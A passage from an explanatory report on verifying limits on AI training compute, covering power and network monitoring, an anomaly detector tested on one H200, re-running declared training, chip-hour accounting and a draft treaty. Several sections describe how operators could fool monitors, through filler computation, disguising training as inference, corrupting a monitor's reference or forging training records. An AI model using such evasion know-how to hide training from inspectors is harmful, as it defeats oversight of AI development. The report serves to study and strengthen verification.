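Both options are simple if the batteries serve a whole building. If the storage is inside the racks, as in Nvidia's design, the meters have to go there too. With 72 chips per rack, the example cluster would fill about 280 racks. The verifier might need to monitor only a random sample of them, since every rack in a synchronised run follows nearly the same cycle.

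When a chip runs filler calculations during pauses in training, its power draw stays steady, so no power meter can reveal the pauses. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the tracker still detected every window when the operator raised the power during pauses. But the operator smoothed only the main run, which may have made the cycles of smaller training jobs at the site easier to detect against the flatter load. The result may not apply where filler runs on every chip, as at Meta. Network traffic would be better evidence there, because the chips still exchange gradients at every step.

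### Must an operator defeat every layer?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that if a verifier monitors the chips, the cluster and the building, an operator has to evade all three at once and spend the resources each evasion requires. How much protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each layer misses 20% of hidden runs and the misses are independent, all three miss the same run 0.8% of the time. If half of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to about 10%.

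A single cause can often distort several readings at once. The same administrators may be able to alter the job records, the telemetry and the flow records. Varying the work in each training step makes the chip's readings, the building's load and the timing of network traffic irregular together. A single cause is less likely to affect both a sealed meter and a protected counter on the chip, since forging both would mean breaking two different kinds of protection.

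The verifier must also decide how many layers have to raise an alarm before it inspects. If one is enough, the operator has to deceive every layer, but three layers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could together raise false alarms almost 3% of the time. If two of the three must raise an alarm, false alarms should be rarer, but the operator needs to deceive only two layers.

Someone also has to compare the readings. The 6 MW discrepancy in the earlier example can be found only if one person has both the telemetry and the meter readings for the same period. Even then, a 5% error in the expected power would be about 1.5 MW, enough to run 1,000 H100s. At present, utilities hold the power data, cloud providers hold the billing records, and developers hold much of the telemetry. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the training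 computation that developers report.

Evidence from people is less likely to fail for the same reasons as evidence from hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that operators can get around both on-chip features and external sensors until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes closer to ready because these need no new technology. Their success depends on how many employees know about any deception and how loyal those employees are to the operator.

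## Does checking readings against a declaration work better?

A classifier that looks for hidden training has to detect it under every disguise an operator might use, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the rules require operators to declare all the work on their chips, the verifier can instead check whether the readings fit the declared work and investigate any that do not, whether or not they look like training.

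Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could fool many methods that rely on readings alone, for example by accepting a 20% slowdown to make training look like inference. In their alternative, an inspector with temporary access to the code measures the chips' power draw during approved work. Later readings must stay close to this baseline.

Matching readings would still settle only part of what a verifier needs to know. The division that Baker and colleagues make between declared and undeclared work comes to four checks:

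- The declared work took place as the operator described it.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large groups of chips exist that nobody has declared.

An operator that wanted to cheat would choose whichever check was weakest, so a verifier gains little by perfecting one and neglecting another.

### A model of permitted work

Kimpson tested the baseline method in November 2026. He found no earlier experiment of this kind with off-chip sensors. He clamped a current probe to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. The declared work was token generation, prompt reading and idle time. The other recordings covered ordinary training, training under five kinds of disguise, and non-AI work.

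His method, the signature check, has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into five-second windows and reduce each one to 25 numbers that describe the pattern of the current but not its strength.
2. Fit an isolation forest to windows of declared work only. This is a set of decision trees, here 500, that divide up the data with random cuts. A window unlike the others needs few cuts to separate it from them, which gives it a high score.
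3. Score separate recordings of declared work from another day, and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows exceed it.
4. During monitoring, score a new window every second and raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not, even though it had not learned from any examples of training. This figure comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method.

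For a separate test day, he hid 192 training episodes, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. He left out four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. Excluding 47 cases in which an alarm was already active when the episode began, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was three seconds. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise.

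Kimpson ran the same test with a conventional classifier, which he had fitted to labelled recordings of training and other work from the same chip. It also detected all 188 episodes, but the two methods raised different false alarms:

| Work on the test day | Hours | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared token generation | 0.475 | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Declared idle time | 8.35 | 1 alarm | No alarms |
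| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

The signature check therefore raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to establish a rate, and the true rate could be as high as about six alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean almost 2,300 an hour across the example cluster's 20,000 chips. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together.

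The last row of the table shows how the two methods differ in purpose. An alarm from the signature check means the chip did something the operator had not declared, which could be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier uses to fit the model and set the threshold. If the reference leaves out something the operator has declared, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does it. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier notices immediately and can record the missing work.

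A monitor fails silently when it misses hidden training but raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working. Kimpson produced a silent failure by including idle time in the recordings that set the threshold but not in those used to fit the model. The model therefore gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold so far that almost no training exceeded it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

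An inspector could make that mistake in good faith, and a dishonest operator might corrupt the reference on purpose with the same result. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely and test the finished monitor on work it knows to be training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all the ordinary training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor with a corrupted reference can pass this test and still miss training that more closely resembles declared work, so the verifier has to test it on that kind of training too.

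Kimpson also found that a reference should cover several days. A reference built from about four minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the token generation he had recorded on other days. The full reference, recorded over several sessions, flagged less than 1%.

### One small model on one chip

The margin between permitted and hidden work was small even with a good reference. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold depended mostly on a single short recording of an idle chip. Kimpson's equipment did not filter out very fast fluctuations, and these may have dominated the idle chip's weak signal, so different equipment could give a different threshold.

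All the AI work used one model with 168 million parameters, about 3,000 times smaller than the model in the example run. A commercial operator would declare many models, with prompts of varying length and a load that changes through the day. The reference has to include each kind of work, and as it becomes more varied, hidden training could more easily resemble something in it. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer declaration. His collection also left out the disguise that worked best against earlier classifiers, and nobody adapted the disguises to his monitor.

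On this chip, the declaration improved detection only slightly. The conventional classifier also found nearly all the training, although it caught only 76% of one disguised run. However, it had learned from the same chip it monitored, and a verifier using examples from its own laboratory would not have that advantage. The signature check avoids this problem because inspectors record the reference on the operator's hardware. For the example cluster, they would have to record it on 20,000 chips or show that one chip's reference works for another, which Kimpson did not test.

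### Running part of the work again

Readings that fit the reference show that a chip did the same kind of work as before. To confirm the details of a declaration, the verifier can repeat some of the work on machines it trusts. For inference, it runs a random sample of the declared prompts again and compares the answers. For training, Baker and colleagues build on proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues in which the developer keeps records that support its claim to have trained a model:

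1. The operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and keeps the code and data it used in between. A checkpoint is a copy of the half-trained model.
2. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
3. Trusted machines load the first checkpoint of each pair and repeat the declared training.
4. The verifier compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If the operator of the example run saved a checkpoint every hour, the 90 days would be divided into 2,160 segments. Repeating 20 of them would take less than 1% of the original computation, or about 17 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. The sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one false segment if a tenth of all segments were false, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred were. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking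 for sudden jumps in the weights.

Reproducing a result does not prove that the operator obtained it as declared, because someone might construct a record that passes the check without doing the training. Baker and colleagues list ways to make this harder, several of them from 2023 work by Choi and colleagues. The verifier can require the run to start from random weights and process its data in a random order, which rules out forgeries that depend on a carefully chosen data order. It can also test whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the text it was most recently trained on, as a genuine one should.

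These defences are rules of thumb that researchers have tested in only a few experiments. A random order is also impossible in reinforcement learning where the model generates its own data during training.

### Results that differ and data that must stay secret

An honest operator's results may not match exactly when the verifier repeats the work. Chips round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives 2,050. Chips that work in parallel do not always add in the same order, and different chip models divide up the work differently. The resulting differences can grow over many training steps.

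The verifier can either accept small differences or force the machines to follow a fixed order, which may slow them down. Baker and colleagues expect a fixed order to slow inference only slightly. For training, they cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record. Any tolerance must still be too small for a dishonest operator to exploit.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle because the verifier's machines need the operator's weights, code and data to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments might come to guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Both sides would therefore have to trust the data centre where the work is repeated. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator guards the building around them and controls what leaves, which might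 be only a "pass" or "fail".

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Repeating declared work cannot reveal what else the chips did. To find that out, the verifier has to compare the work it has confirmed with the site's total capacity. One of Baker and colleagues' methods divides the confirmed operations by the rate an efficient operator would achieve, which gives the chip-hours the work should have taken.

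The example run used 43.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes that an efficient operator would reach 50%, the run accounts for only 34.6 million. The remaining 8.6 million chip-hours would be enough for another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the example's working rate, which is more than the EU's threshold. The operator may have been inefficient, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help it improve. If the verifier assumed 40% instead, an operator that secretly reached 50% could hide its use of those 8.6 million chip-hours.

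Other readings could reduce this uncertainty. Repeating the work also shows how much energy it needs, which can greatly tighten the limit on hidden work if the verifier knows the clock speed. Another method from Baker and colleagues counts only the chip-hours whose readings match confirmed work, and Kimpson's experiment supports it on a small scale. Baker and colleagues caution that an operator might find a way to do the declared work faster while keeping the expected pattern of readings.

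In 2026 these methods existed only as proposals and small experiments. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found re-running in three of them and some form of proof of training in four. They conclude that solutions have been proposed for monitored sites, but researchers still have to work out the details and reduce the costs.

### Information that only a declaration supplies

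A declaration can provide much of the information about a model that hardware readings lack. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare the weights, the training code, and the data used in training and in service. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who trained partly on virology papers, declared only general web text. Repeating a segment of the training would probably expose the false declaration, because different text leads to different weights. The verifier could also use the trusted machines to test the declared model for dangerous abilities.

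Declared checkpoints and data sources would also let the verifier add up the computation from all of a model's runs, including the work of chips that generated answers for reinforcement learning.

Small amounts of work could still go undetected. Baker and colleagues explain that their methods might confirm a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not one about all of it, because the last few per cent take too little computation to be noticeable. A developer could honestly declare an entire training run and then fine-tune the model undetected on a few chips.

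### Chips that nobody has declared

Neither the signature check nor re-running reveals anything about a site the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less computation. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, however small the limit, but a smaller hidden site is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building.

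They estimate that investigators can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal them. If an operator does try to conceal its sites, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the example's working rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about three days.

Ownership records give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would mainly need to search for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began.

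### Chip use in the draft treaty of November 2025

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines declarations with most of the other methods. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval for those above 10^22. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would report its code, its data and the expected number of operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site.

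Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and register the chips. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

Article VII covers how operators use the declared chips. It lets the treaty's technical body choose among several kinds of evidence:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at the site
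- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- monitoring functions in the chips, including a way to disable them remotely
- the operator's declarations, and re-running to confirm them

The technical body could also restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth, number formats or connections to each other, so that they could still do permitted inference but not large training runs. The verifier would then depend less on interpreting readings, although compressed updates have made limits on connections less effective. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

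The threshold is so low that the example cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. Over 90 days, the verifier would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the cluster's work, but the chip-hours calculation left 20% unexplained. A check that takes 17 days would also come too late to stop a run, whereas an alarm like Kimpson's could come within seconds if it worked at this scale.

Article VII therefore has a fallback. If the technical body decides that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence in controlling declared sites largely on this option, since it works even if every subtler method fails. But shutdown would stop the existing AI services that the treaty is meant to allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments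 do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and propose introducing it in stages.
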